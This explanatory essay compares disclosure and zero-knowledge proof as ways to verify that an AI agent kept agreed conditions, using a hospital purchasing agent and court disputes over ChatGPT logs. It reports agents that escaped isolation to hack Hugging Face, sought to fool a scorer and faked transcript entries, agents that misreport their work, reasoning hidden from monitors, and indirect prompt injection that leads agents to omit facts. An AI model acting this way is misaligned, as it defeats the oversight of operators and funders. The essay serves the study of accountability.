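# Disclosure and proof as ways of establishing trust in autonomous systems

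## The problem of trusting an agent one cannot watch

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that takes actions such as making payments, sending messages or opening files without a person approving each step. People who depend on an agent but do not run it often need to know whether it behaved as agreed. Whoever runs the agent can help them check this through disclosure or proof. Disclosure means handing over the record of what the agent did so that they can judge it. Proof means giving evidence that the agent kept to the agreed terms while keeping the record private. Both ideas predate today's AI agents. Companies have long opened their books to auditors, and cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on proofs that keep the underlying data secret.

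Take a hospital that receives a grant and lets a purchasing agent spend it. In one month the agent takes 1,200 logged actions, including 40 payments that total €43,200. The funder attached three conditions to the money:

- (a) total spending of at most €50,000;
- (b) payments only to approved suppliers;
- (c) no patient file opened.

At the end of the month, the funder wants to know whether the hospital's agent followed its rules. The hospital could send the agent's full log, but that would also reveal suppliers' confidential quotes and details of what patients need.

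The conditions require checking different amounts of the log. Checking (a) means adding 40 numbers, and checking (b) means comparing 40 names with a list. Checking (c) means examining all 1,200 actions, because opening a single file would break the condition and any sample of the log could miss that action.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and holds its record, in this case the hospital. The observer is whoever must decide whether to trust the agent. Here that is the funder, but it could also be a client, a regulator or a member of the public. The record is everything the operator keeps about what the agent did: its actions, calls to outside software, messages, written reasoning, settings and model version. An agreed condition is a statement about the agent's conduct, fixed in advance, that is either true or false of the record, such as "the agent spends at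 most €50,000". The funder may also care whether the agent spends the money wisely, but the record alone does not settle that, so it cannot be an agreed condition.

Agents that act on real systems are no longer unusual. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and separated those that only read or analyse data from those that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending money. Tools that change something rose from 27% of total usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated usage from downloads, so the figures measure what people installed, not what their agents did. Software development accounts for about 90% of the downloads, so a hospital purchasing agent is still far from typical, although Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area.

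### Trusting the agent and trusting the hospital

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude (here the funder's), from trustworthiness, which is a property of whatever the funder trusts. It also separates two ways in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. A funder who studies a skilfully forged log may have justified trust in an agent that broke every condition. A funder who believes an honest hospital out of good nature has well-grounded trust but no evidence for it. Disclosure and proof both provide evidence. They don't make the agent behave better, except perhaps indirectly, since an operator who expects to answer for the record may set the agent up more carefully.

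Trust also has a scope. Philosophers commonly treat it as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. Here the agreed conditions of the grant spell out X. The funder has to decide whether to trust the hospital and its agent to meet those conditions, not whether the hospital is good or the agent is safe in general.

The trusted party is harder to identify, because the agent and its operator can fail separately. If a fault leads the agent to open a patient file, and the hospital notices and tells the funder, the agent was unreliable but the hospital was honest. The failure is the operator's if a member of staff uses the agent's account to pay a friend's company and deletes the entry, even though the agent itself kept to all three conditions.

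There is a philosophical reason for keeping the two apart. On Annette Baier's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, people can betray those who trust them, but an alarm clock that fails to ring only disappoints its owner, who relied on it without trusting it in the full sense. A purchasing agent seems closer to the clock, though some philosophers write about trust in robots and the usage is not settled. The hospital, which chose the model, wrote the instructions and granted access to the bank account, can plainly betray trust. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) makes the related point that accountability covers the people, policies and oversight around an agent as well as the technology.

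The funder learns nearly everything it knows about the agent through the hospital. If it has to take the hospital's word for what the log contains, it can't have better grounds for trusting the agent than it has for trusting the hospital. Evidence the funder can check for itself would make it less dependent on the hospital's word, and the hospital's possible answers differ mainly in how much of that evidence they provide.

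### Three answers the hospital can give

The simplest answer is for the hospital to write back that the agent met all three conditions. It may have copied that sentence from the agent's own monthly summary. This reveals no quotes or patient information, but it gives the funder nothing to check.

With disclosure, the hospital sends the funder the record. The funder adds up the 40 payments, checks the payees against its list of approved suppliers, and searches the 1,200 actions for a patient file. In doing so, it also sees every quote.

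With proof, the funder receives a small piece of data for each condition, and a program on the funder's own computer accepts or rejects it. The data is usually a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The funder would learn that the total was at most €50,000 but not that it was €43,200.

Gopalakrishna (2026) argues in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* that agents now answer one another's questions either with claims in ordinary language, which cannot be verified, or with raw data, which reveals far more than the question requires. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) gives a commercial example of the same problem. A supplier's agent tells a manufacturer's agent that the supplier is financially stable and has a low carbon footprint, but the manufacturer's agent cannot check these claims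 because the records behind them are confidential. Human auditors currently do the checking, and CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. CCTI is not a neutral judge, since it exists to build the cryptographic alternative, and it presents the benefits of that alternative as a hypothesis.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research agency, funds the programme. *Scaling Trust* (2026), which sets out the programme, requires agents to report the outcome of their dealings in a form their users can inspect and verify. In one example, similar to the hospital's situation, a citizen lets a researcher verify something about a health record without handing the record over. ARIA presents this as a capability to be achieved by the end of the programme, which suggests that it is not yet ordinary practice.

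### Why an agent's own word is weak evidence

None of this machinery would be necessary if agents described their own work reliably. The most direct evidence that they don't comes from coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the logs behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In one session, an agent said it had repaired a database's set-up, but its repair routine discarded every instruction it should have run. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Some of the claims counted in the study went further than the log supported without being outright false, but a funder can do little with those either.

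Agents also leave things out of their reports. According to *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), agents could supply 93.6% of the tested facts about the state of a task when asked directly, but readers could recover only 52.0% from the agents' reports. A funder who did not know what to ask would learn only what could be recovered from the reports.

Better models may not solve this by themselves. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) had agents label their own progress during simulated customer-service work. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct in roughly nine cases out of ten once a task was complete, but in no more than 11.5% of cases part-way through. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, got every mid-task label right if one ignores a formatting error, but it labelled only 48.1% of completed tasks correctly and reported the rest as unfinished. A purchasing agent might well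 be more reliable when it reports "I stayed under €50,000", which is a simpler claim than most in these studies, but the studies did not test that.

An agent's statement can also be false because someone else manipulated the agent. A supplier can put instructions to the agent in a quote it will read, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which attackers tried to make an agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email got the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from an otherwise normal summary. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models in the competition, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The attackers knew more about their targets than real ones usually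 would, and the models were mostly from the 2025 generation, so the exact rates should not carry over to the hospital, but the same kind of attack is possible there. A supplier who gets an agent to overpay may also get it to report that nothing went wrong that month.

Asking the agent a second time does not help much because, as Gopalakrishna points out, the assurance comes through the same channel as the attack. An assurance in prose also binds nobody. It names no exact condition or version of the rules, so the hospital could later say it had meant something else.

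### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Yang and colleagues could catch false reports because they had logs to check the reports against. This check works only if nobody has altered the logs, and the funder has no reason to assume that when the hospital keeps the only copy. Standard cryptographic tools, which also underlie most systems of proof, offer some help.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length, from one invoice to a month's log, into a 256-bit string. The same input always gives the same string, but changing an invoice by one cent gives a string that looks entirely different. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash.

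Hashes can also tie the entries of a log together. In Gopalakrishna's system each new entry receives the hash

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{entry}_i)$$

where the double bar means joining two pieces of data end to end. Every hash therefore depends on all the entries before it. If someone at the hospital alters entry 700, then $h_{700}$ changes, and so does every later hash up to $h_{1200}$. This protects the funder only if the last hash has already left the hospital. An operator with the sole copy of the chain can rewrite entry 700, recompute the 501 hashes from that point on, and present a log that looks perfectly consistent. So the hospital should send $h_{1200}$ to the funder as soon as the month closes. It is 32 bytes long and contains no readable quote or patient detail.

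A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A hospital that signs $h_{1200}$ cannot plausibly disown that log later. The funder signs the conditions, so that nobody can change €50,000 to €500,000 unnoticed. Gopalakrishna requires signed rules because a compromised agent that could write its own rules would register a loose one and comply with it. A signed statement of which software was loaded on a machine is called an attestation, and it is usually signed by a chip. A signature establishes where a message came from and that it is intact, but not that its contents are true, so a supplier can validly sign a false invoice.

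A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data, so that nobody can change the data later without detection. A plain hash almost does the job, but it fails when the data are easy to guess. Suppose the hospital sends the funder the hash of its monthly total. Counted in cents, there are only about five million possible totals up to €50,000, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in seconds and see which one matches. The remedy is to mix in a long random number $r$:

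$$C = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{total} \,\|\, r)$$

The hospital sends $C$ and keeps the total and $r$. The funder cannot test guesses at the total without $r$, so the total stays hidden. The hospital cannot find a different total and random number that produce the same $C$, so it is bound to its original total. People usually compare this to handing over a locked box while keeping the key.

The hospital can commit to its entire record in the same way. It can then open the commitment by giving the funder the record and the random number, so the funder can recompute $C$ and confirm that this is the record the hospital fixed at the end of the month. Or it can keep the record secret and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the committed record meets the conditions.

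## Disclosure: letting an observer judge the full record

If the hospital opens its commitment by handing over the log, it is disclosing. In full disclosure, the observer gets everything the operator kept about the relevant period.

An explanation, unlike disclosure, gives the reason the agent did something, for instance that it chose a more expensive supplier because the cheaper one could not deliver before the weekend. The hospital can give a true explanation without showing any log entries, and an observer who sees every payment in the log may still not know why any of them was made.

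Disclosure also differs from publishing general facts about a system. AI developers release test results and descriptions of safety measures, often in a document called a system card, and these are the same for every customer. The funder may learn from them how often such agents make mistakes, but not whether this one opened a patient file last month.

### From record to verdict

An observer must establish that the record is complete, confirm that it is authentic, work out what it means, and then reach a judgement. A failure at any of these four steps undermines the judgement.

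A record is complete if it contains every action the agent took in the period. This requires every route by which the agent can act to pass through the logging software, and nobody with a motive to hide something should be able to switch that software off. The record is incomplete if the agent acts through a second login that the software doesn't cover, or if the hospital removes entries before it sends the log. One missing entry can reverse the answer. The 40 payments in the log total €43,200, so an unlogged payment of €8,000 would bring the total to €51,200 and break condition (a). The funder can't find that payment in the log, so it needs an outside source, such as the hospital's bank statement or, for condition (c), the access records of the system that stores the patient files.

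A record is authentic if its entries are the ones the logging software wrote at the time and they correctly show what happened. If someone feeds the software false data, it records a false entry, and the hash only helps show whether that entry was changed later.

To interpret the record, the observer must know what the entries refer to. A line showing that the agent read document 88213 means little unless the observer knows whether that document is an invoice or a patient's file. If the hospital provides the explanation, the funder must again rely on the hospital's word. The record can also be too long to review. A person can read 1,200 entries in a day or two, but a busier agent could produce that many in an hour.

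In the last step, the observer compares what it has understood with the agreed conditions. Clear conditions make this nearly mechanical, though even condition (b) can be disputed if a supplier was on the approved list when the agent ordered but not when it paid. The observer must also be free to reach an unwelcome verdict. A funder that has already announced the project as a success may read the log leniently.

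### What a hash chain can and cannot reveal

A hash-chained log protects only the actions that were recorded in it. Suppose the agent opened a patient file just after its 699th logged action. If the software logged this as entry 700, and the funder already holds the month's last hash, the hospital cannot remove the entry without detection.

Now suppose the agent opened the file through a login that the software did not cover. The next action the software sees becomes entry 700, and the software computes

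$$h_{700} = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{699} \,\|\, \mathrm{entry}_{700})$$

exactly as it should. The opened file appears nowhere in this formula. The funder can recompute all 1,200 hashes and find every one of them correct. The chain reveals any editing after the hospital sent the last hash, but it cannot reveal an omission from before that.

The same goes for an entry that the hospital deletes before it sends the hash. Sending a hash every hour instead of every month would give it at most an hour to delete an entry. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal an action that the software failed to detect, because that action never gets a number. Numbering works better if someone else does it. If the bank numbers every payment order it receives from the agent, and the log skips from order 22 to order 24, the funder knows to ask for order 23.

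### Finding what nobody thought to ask about

The main strength of disclosure is that the observer can notice something the agreed conditions don't cover. A funder that reads the log might see that 12 of the 40 payments went to one supplier for €990 each, just below the €1,000 at which staff had to approve a purchase. None of the three conditions forbids this. The funder would not learn of the pattern from the answers to three questions alone, but with the log it can also ask who knew about the threshold.

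The investigations of an incident in July 2026 tested this on a very large record. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses. It intended to keep the agents isolated, but they found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, on an outside assessment of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI and the outside reviewers both published their accounts on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's account was 37 pages long and the reviewers' was 91.

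METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood, describes the access the reviewers had. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and written reasoning of one agent, and a copy of the improvised message board the agents had used. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

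#### How complete the record was

The reviewers first received about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found the author of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that used the board. This time the reviewers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to an agent in the set or a script written by one.

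This check compares one record with another, as the funder would with a bank statement, but it is weaker because OpenAI supplied both records. METR also found that agents had communicated in other places, though probably much less, and that many transcripts were missing short stretches of activity. It estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of what happened on the board.

The additional transcripts changed what the reviewers found. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR reviewers, lists five things she had wrong before the investigation, including its scale and the agents' goals. She adds that the team learned only on its second-to-last day how far the agents had gone in trying to manipulate their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, an agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. An earlier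 search for deception had missed these faked entries, and a review that stopped after the second visit would have missed them too. The seven questions that OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed on beforehand included whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions, but not whether the transcripts themselves were accurate.

A hash chain would not have exposed the fakes either, because they were already false when the software recorded them. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not exclude subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control over the system that held it to edit or delete messages. METR thought this probably hadn't mattered but could not rule it out. A hash of the board, stored elsewhere on 13 July, would have shown whether anyone altered the messages already there over the following week.

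#### How three people read 70,000 messages

The reviewers read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves, but gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Simple pattern searches sorted the messages by type, such as questions, results and pieces of files. The AI agents then went through every transcript twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them, and rated what they found from 1 to 5. Other agents examined the top-rated passages along with random samples and wrote reports, which came to well over a thousand pages. The reviewers checked what they could and traced messages back to the transcripts to see what the senders had been doing at the time.

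METR lists this reliance on AI agents among the main limitations of its investigation. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code under an innocuous description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader objected that the method would fail catastrophically if the models really were scheming together. METR largely concedes this, since it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it. Reading everything by hand was hardly practical, though, because many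 individual transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

#### What the reviewers concluded about motive

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to generate the answer to any task in the test. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it, although OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

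The numbers behind this conclusion are less clear-cut. An AI agent classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' runs. When it had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail.

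OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a simpler account, in which the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. OpenAI's shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to METR's account. It also gives the search for solutions as a main reason for the agents' behavior, but adds that many agents that already had the right answer kept going because of the scorer. The difference is probably one of emphasis, but a member of the public who read only the technical report would get a different idea of what the agents wanted.

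OpenAI and METR disagree more sharply about the faked entries. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from those transcripts, but METR guessed that a scoring model would have used transcripts like the ones METR received. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the logs.

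#### The limits of the review

OpenAI set the terms of the review and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used similar message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The terms also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The reviewers could not run the model behind most of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, covering causes as well as behaviour, could take weeks or months.

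OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' report, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. But METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls while drafting. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because its authors need OpenAI's goodwill for their next investigation. That criticism of the terms is fair, but the reviewers did publish findings, about motive and about the logs, that fit badly with OpenAI's own account. Reviewers who only wanted to please the company would probably have left those out.

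### Written reasoning as evidence

METR's conclusion about motive depends heavily on the agents' chain of thought, the text they wrote to themselves as they worked. The hospital's log also contains such text, and the funder might too readily take it as a true account of why the agent acted as it did.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for an answer they had taken from the hint.

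In the Hugging Face transcripts, by contrast, the agents reasoned very explicitly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, according to OpenAI. METR searched for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it, even though many were eager to falsify their recorded actions. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running on these tests, so OpenAI established this only in retrospect.

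*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) suggests why both results can be right. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so its text may be a justification it produces afterwards. For a task with many difficult steps, the model needs the text to work out the answer, so it is much harder to leave out what matters. This applies to an attack that takes days, but not to approving one slightly inflated invoice.

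Training can also make the text less informative. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model penalised for writing about its intention to cheat learned to cheat without writing about it. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which may be why its agents' reasoning was so frank. A funder would need to know whether the developer of the hospital's model was equally careful.

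Written reasoning is therefore more useful for showing that an agent did something wrong than for showing that it didn't. If the purchasing agent wrote that it would open a patient's file to check a dosage, the funder has a strong reason to look for that file in the log, but if the agent wrote nothing about patients, the funder still has to check all 1,200 actions.

### Seeing, conforming and justifying

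Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) that the ideal of transparency rests on the mistaken assumption that anyone who can see inside a system will understand it and can then hold someone responsible for it. Organisations can disclose so much that observers miss the important parts. Observers may also see a wrong clearly but have no power to do anything about it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues had similar doubts about transparency and turned to proof instead in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017).

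The Hugging Face review partly supports this objection, since three specialists with most of the record still had to rely on AI agents to read it. But their understanding improved as they received more of the record, which was also how they found the faked entries. The objection is weaker when the question is narrow, since the funder can add up 40 payments without understanding anything about language models. It is strongest when the observer hopes to find something nobody thought to ask about, because that requires understanding the whole record. Ananny and Crawford's point about power applies in both cases, though a funder that can withhold the next grant has more power than most observers.

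In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), Andrea Prat warns that being observed changes what people do. In his economic model, an employer hires an expert of unknown ability. The expert has private information about which action is best, and more able experts have better information. The expert also wants to look able. If the employer can see the action, and able experts usually choose A, then an expert whose information favours B may choose A anyway. This makes the decision worse, and it also makes it harder for the employer to tell who is able, because everyone acts alike. Prat finds that observing the consequences of a decision does not create this problem in the same way.

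For the hospital, conformity could mean an agent that always buys from the best-known approved supplier, even when a lesser-known one offers better value. A purchasing agent has no career to protect, so it won't necessarily conform for the reasons a person would. But it could learn to conform if the developer rewards agents for logs that look good to reviewers, or hospital staff, who do have careers to protect, could write instructions that make it conform. Conforming to the agreed conditions themselves is harmless, because the funder wants the agent to follow the rule against opening patient files.

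The Hugging Face agents suggest a worse possibility than Prat's. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and many searched for ways to make the transcripts look right while they kept cheating. Disclosure can create the same incentive wherever an agent's success depends on how its record looks, which is a reason to keep the logging software out of the agent's reach.

C. Thi Nguyen's objection in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) concerns experts who have to justify themselves to outsiders, even though their reasons often depend on training and experience that outsiders lack. Onora O'Neill had argued that the demand for transparency leads people to invent reasons for the public. Nguyen thinks it can also change how experts act, because they may come to do only what they can justify to the public. A hospital's buyers might know that nurses struggle with the cheapest brand of catheter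 and waste many of them. If the buyers expect a funder to review every purchase and ask about the price, they may tell the agent to buy that brand anyway because the choice is easy to defend.

Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, and he sees no neat way to resolve the conflict. The agreed conditions partly resolve it. They cover whether the agent stayed within €50,000, not whether each purchase was wise, so the hospital doesn't have to justify buying the more expensive catheter to the funder. But a funder that holds the full log can still ask about the catheters. If it promised to check only the three conditions, the buyers could use their judgement more freely, but the funder would have to ignore the twelve payments of €990.

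## The disclosure dilemma: exposure and the need to trust the observer

A funder that receives the hospital's full log can do much more with it than check three conditions. It can compare every supplier's prices, guess which illnesses the patients have, and study how the hospital protects its bank account. To earn the funder's trust, the hospital has to hand over material that the funder could misuse. Written as an argument, the dilemma has four premises and a conclusion:

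1. The funder needs evidence before it can trust the agent.
2. Only the full record is enough evidence.
3. The record contains material that would harm someone if others knew it.
4. Anyone who holds the record can use it, leak it or have to surrender it to a court.
5. So the hospital, and the patients and suppliers who appear in the record, must now trust the funder.

The conclusion is worst for the patients and suppliers. The hospital at least chose to apply for the grant, but most patients will never learn that the funder exists.

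### What the hospital's log could expose

Exposure is the harm that can follow when others learn what a record contains. Some of this harm is commercial. Suppose a supplier of surgical gloves gave the hospital an unusually low quote on the understanding that it would stay private. If the quote gets out, a rival will know exactly what price to beat, and the supplier's other customers will ask for the same discount. The hospital loses too, because the supplier will probably not offer it such a price again. If the agent also recorded the highest price it was prepared to pay, future sellers who saw that figure could hold out for it.

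Patients can lose their privacy even if the agent kept to condition (c) and opened no patient file. An order for a drug that treats one rare disease, together with a ward and a delivery date, may be enough for someone in a small town to work out who is ill. The hospital can renegotiate a price after a leak, but it can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis. Gopalakrishna warns that audit logs store sensitive values a second time and so become a "shadow database". If a hospital guards its patient files but emails the agent's log to a funder, it leaves this second copy unprotected.

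The log could also help an attacker, because it lists the systems the agent can reach and the account names it uses. A fraudster who read that the agent had accepted a supplier's new bank details by email would learn that this method works. The hospital would bear most of the cost of a theft, but an attack that shut down its computers would hurt anyone who needed treatment that week.

Finally, people who know a rule can find ways around it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax cheats who learn how the authorities choose whom to audit. The equivalent in the hospital's log is the €1,000 threshold for staff approval. A supplier who knows this threshold can split a large order into invoices of €990, and try the same at every hospital with similar settings. This raises health costs for the public.

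The contents of a record can endanger the public more directly. According to HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case*, a US judge ruled on 3 December 2026 that the ChatGPT conversations of the person behind a mass shooting in Canada should become public. The judge refused OpenAI's request to keep them sealed but allowed the company to black out tactical advice and instructions for making explosives and other weapons.

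How much harm an entry does depends on who reads it. The glove supplier's quote is fairly safe to show to the funder's accountant but dangerous to show to a competitor. When the operator and observer are rival firms or states, the observer may be the party the operator most wants to keep from reading the entries.

### Which premise can the hospital reject?

The funder might not need evidence before it trusts the hospital. It could write into the grant that the hospital must repay the money if the agent broke a condition. A hospital that expected its agent to misbehave would then hesitate to sign. Many ordinary contracts rely on such penalties, but they work only if someone discovers the breach. Overspending will probably show up in the hospital's accounts, whereas an opened patient file may leave no trace outside the log and the hospital's own systems. The funder therefore still needs evidence,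 though it can wait until later to get it.

Some records are safe to disclose. If an agent only compares public train timetables, its operator can publish the whole log and the dilemma doesn't arise. The hospital's log is harder to make safe. If the hospital deletes only the patients' names, the rare drug still identifies one of them, but if it deletes the drug as well, the funder can no longer tell what the payment was for.

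The hospital could bind the funder with a confidentiality agreement. Contracts, redaction and secure reading rooms all reduce the risk of a leak, but the funder could still use the log in ways that break no rule. Once it has read the hospital's quotes, it can't forget them when it decides how much to offer next year. It may also share the log with firms that work for it. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) describes a similar complaint, a lawsuit in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI let outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. These were only allegations at the time of the report, in September 2026.

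A contract between the hospital and the funder doesn't bind a court either. A lawyer writing on Mondaq in 2026 argues that courts and governments will inevitably obtain the records people leave with AI companies. He cites *United States v. Heppner*, in which a judge held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude were not privileged, although the defendant had meant them to inform his talks with his attorney. He also describes a warrant that required an AI provider to search for prompts on a particular subject and identify the user. In his view, data are safe only if nobody can link them to a person. This would be difficult for the hospital, which needs to know whom it paid and why. With a proof, the funder would not hold a second copy of the records, though a court could still obtain the hospital's copy.

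The remaining premise is that only the full record is enough. This is false if a proof lets the funder check its three conditions without seeing the log. The conclusion then doesn't follow, however dangerous the log is, because the funder never holds it. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that disclosing source code is often unnecessary, because computer science offers other ways to check a decision, and often insufficient, because the code is too complex to show that the decision was fair.

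The series of twelve payments of €990 is the best support for the premise, because it broke no condition and showed up only in the log. The premise therefore seems false for questions the parties settle in advance, but close to true for questions that occur to an observer only while reading the log.

If the hospital tried to check the funder in turn, it would face the same problem the funder had to begin with. It could ask for a list of everyone at the funder who opened its log, but the funder would keep that list, so the hospital would have to decide whether to believe a record that someone else controls.

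### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright dispute in New York brought most of these arguments before a court. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) recounts that the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 and that other news organisations joined it. They object to the companies' use of millions of news articles to build their AI systems. The publishers wanted OpenAI's logs of users' questions and ChatGPT's answers to find out what ChatGPT does with those articles. Although the logs come from a chatbot rather than an agent that makes payments, the positions are the same. OpenAI is the operator, the publishers are the observers, and the users are third parties with no say in the matter.

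OpenAI and the publishers first argued about how many conversations the sample should include. In a December 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) says that the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted the 20 million that OpenAI had offered. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and education customers.

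In October 2025 the publishers asked for all 20 million conversations. OpenAI said it had agreed only to a sample that the parties could search. It offered to search for keywords and runs of words matching the publishers' articles, and to hand over the conversations it found. It would run classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type, on the rest, so that the publishers could learn what people use ChatGPT for without reading what they wrote. By OpenAI's account, the publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were specifically relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

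In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decided for the publishers and required OpenAI to produce the entire sample. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why removing identifying details from every conversation, together with the existing protective order on what the parties could do with evidence, did not protect its users well enough. She also cited a California case in which a court had ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to produce a complete sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the California court never had to consider an objection based on users' privacy.

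On 3 December, Wang upheld her decision. She found that conversations containing no news articles were also relevant, because OpenAI's defence rests on fair use, a US legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. One factor in fair use is the effect on the market for the original work, and Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that ordinary conversations might show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, the logs were also relevant to OpenAI's accusation that the Times had manipulated evidence. A day later, Wang told OpenAI to give the same conversations to a second group of plaintiffs, which OpenAI said had not filed a motion for them.

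#### OpenAI's objections and the ruling

OpenAI took its objections to District Judge Sidney Stein. It argued that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers does not make a conversation harmless, since the user may still have described an illness, a trading strategy or an immigration problem. Removing them doesn't guarantee anonymity either. In 2006, AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also quoted an appeals court, which said in a 2010 case about wiretapped calls that a protective order can't be sufficient because it doesn't stop the first disclosure. It also complained of a double standard, because the Times had so far successfully resisted handing over logs of its own use of OpenAI's models.

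Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to Lee, he considered the users' privacy adequately protected by the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details and the protective order. He also distinguished the wiretap case, because ChatGPT users had submitted their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. They had not submitted them to the New York Times, though, and the dilemma is about this transfer from one holder to another.

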